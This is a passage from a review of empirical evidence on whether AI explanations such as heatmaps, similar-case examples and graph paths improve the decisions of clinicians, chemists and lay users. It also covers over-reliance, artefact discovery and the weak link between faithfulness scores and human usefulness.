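Other careful studies in the review had similar results. Saliency maps did not improve the diagnoses of 16 orthopaedists. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with more detailed explanations than with the AI's suggestion alone. Access to an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency physicians reading chest X-rays during normal work. That study tested the prediction and heatmap together, and we can't tell whether the physicians distrusted the AI, had no time for it, or already agreed with it.

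*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that explanations helped dermatologists. The 76 participants had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9 percent with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations. The effect was small (0.29 standard deviations) and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The researchers designed these explanations to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result does not carry over to an ordinary heatmap.

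The type of explanation may matter more than whether one is given. Ud Din and colleagues report the best results for explanations that use examples or medical concepts. In one study of 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In another, 118 people without medical training rated LRP, LIME or counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change for the AI to reach a different diagnosis. They preferred the counterfactual images on every measure. The result for counterfactual images is based on ratings, but the result for similar cases agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet.

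### Over-reliance

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an output, whether or not the output is right. Participants in *HIVE* found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations tended to agree with the classifier's mistakes on altered dog photographs more often than people who saw only its confidence.

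An explanation can improve people's average accuracy in judging a model's answers while making them over-rely on the model. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time, and people accept 80 percent of its answers without being able to tell good ones from bad. They judge 0.75·0.8 + 0.25·0.2 = 65 percent of the answers correctly. If seeing a heatmap leads them to accept 90 percent, without helping them tell good answers from bad, the figure rises to 70 percent, but they also accept more wrong answers. Experiments therefore have to report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

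Only six of the 51 studies with clinicians in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly measured whether explanations made people more or less likely to follow wrong advice, and only two of those found a benefit. In one of the other four, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86 percent of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included mistakes. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the explanations contributed, because clinicians may follow bad advice even without explanations. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percent when the AI's advice was correct and fell by 7 percent when it was incorrect.

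The review describes, but did not formally include, a more direct experiment with 92 radiologists. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand, so faults in an explanation method could not have affected the result. The heatmaps still did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. In another study, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

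*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, cites one that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect AI recommendations and found that those who also saw explanations were better overall at accepting the good recommendations and rejecting the bad ones. The review found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 studies, but three of these also reported over-reliance or a related bias.

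### Graph explanations with chemists and medical experts

In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) asked chemists 19 questions about which of nine pictures, two of them random, best marked the atoms that make a molecule soluble in water. Their own network, SEAL, adds up a separate contribution from each fragment of a molecule. Its pictures won 14 of the questions, while those from GNNExplainer, the gradient and guided backpropagation won none.

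The chemists answered a question about chemistry, not about what the network had used, so their votes measure plausibility. The votes also did not match the results of the paper's tests with known answers. Guided backpropagation beat the deconvolutional network on six of the seven artificial tasks, yet chemists sometimes preferred the deconvolutional network and never preferred guided backpropagation. The votes and the artificial tasks involved different prediction problems, but the mismatch is a reason not to substitute expert preference for a test of faithfulness.

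Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, ran a similar survey with 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer. For an ordinary network, the chemists did not choose maps from CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, significantly more often than random ones. They did prefer maps from a network the researchers had trained to keep its internal features separate.

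Only one of these studies measured performance. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024) describes TxGNN, a graph network that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. It explains a prediction with paths through a graph of medical knowledge, such as from the drug to a gene to the disease. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 predictions. With explanations, their accuracy was 46 percent higher (p = 0.044) and their confidence was 49 percent higher. They also took longer to decide.

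This is the best evidence so far that a graph explanation can help experts, but it comes from a pilot with 12 people. Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so anything that made participants more willing to agree would also have raised their accuracy. The paths also contain medical facts that some participants may not have known, and learning them could help even if the network had not used them.

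### Discoveries of artefacts

The best-known argument that heatmaps are useful is that researchers have used them to find faults in models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. The heatmaps highlighted a corner of the photograph where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier report a horse. The classifier was an older type of model, not a deep network, but deep networks can pick up similar shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier also relied on a shortcut, the word "Posting".

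The researchers confirmed the discovery by changing the photographs, so accepting it does not require trusting LRP. A heatmap that leads to even one good experiment is useful, even if the method is unfaithful on other images.

Such cases have no control group, however. We cannot learn from them how many heatmaps someone looked at before finding the fault, how many faults the heatmaps missed, or whether a person looking through the horse pictures would have noticed the tag without the heatmaps. Researchers are also more likely to publish a striking discovery than a search that found nothing.

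Colin and colleagues used a control group to test whether explanations help people detect one artefact, a classifier's reliance on the background to tell huskies from wolves. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the biased classifier's output much better than people who did not. However, the background is a large and visible cue, so this is a favourable case for heatmaps.

Adebayo and colleagues got less encouraging results with a wider range of faults. In their 2020 debugging study, participants who had to decide whether a model was defective relied mainly on its predicted labels and not on the heatmaps, as Nguyen and colleagues also note. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on artefacts they had chosen. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user did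 not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. Heatmaps are therefore better for suggesting faults to test for than for showing that a model has no such fault.

### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues found only a weak, possibly negative, relationship between how useful their six methods were to people and how well the methods scored on the deletion test. Some of the methods that helped people least with the wolves and leaves were among the best on deletion. This matters because researchers could avoid much of the expense of human studies if removal tests identified the explanations that help people most.

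For individual images, Nguyen and colleagues found similarly weak correlations between people's accuracy and three automatic scores. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. But these scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object, not how faithfully it reflects the model.

The evidence against faithfulness scores therefore comes mostly from one comparison of six methods on three problems. Deletion scores also depend on the replacement value, so a weak correlation may mean that deletion measures faithfulness poorly. Differences in readability could also explain a weak correlation. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the husky and wolf problem, and people may learn more from a smooth Grad-CAM map than from a more accurate scatter of pixels.

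Baer and colleagues controlled how faithful the heatmaps were, so they did not need to measure it. In their experiment with curves, people predicted the simulated AI's behavior much better when the heatmaps were fully correct. Faithfulness can therefore matter a great deal to users, even if the deletion score poorly predicts which method will help them.
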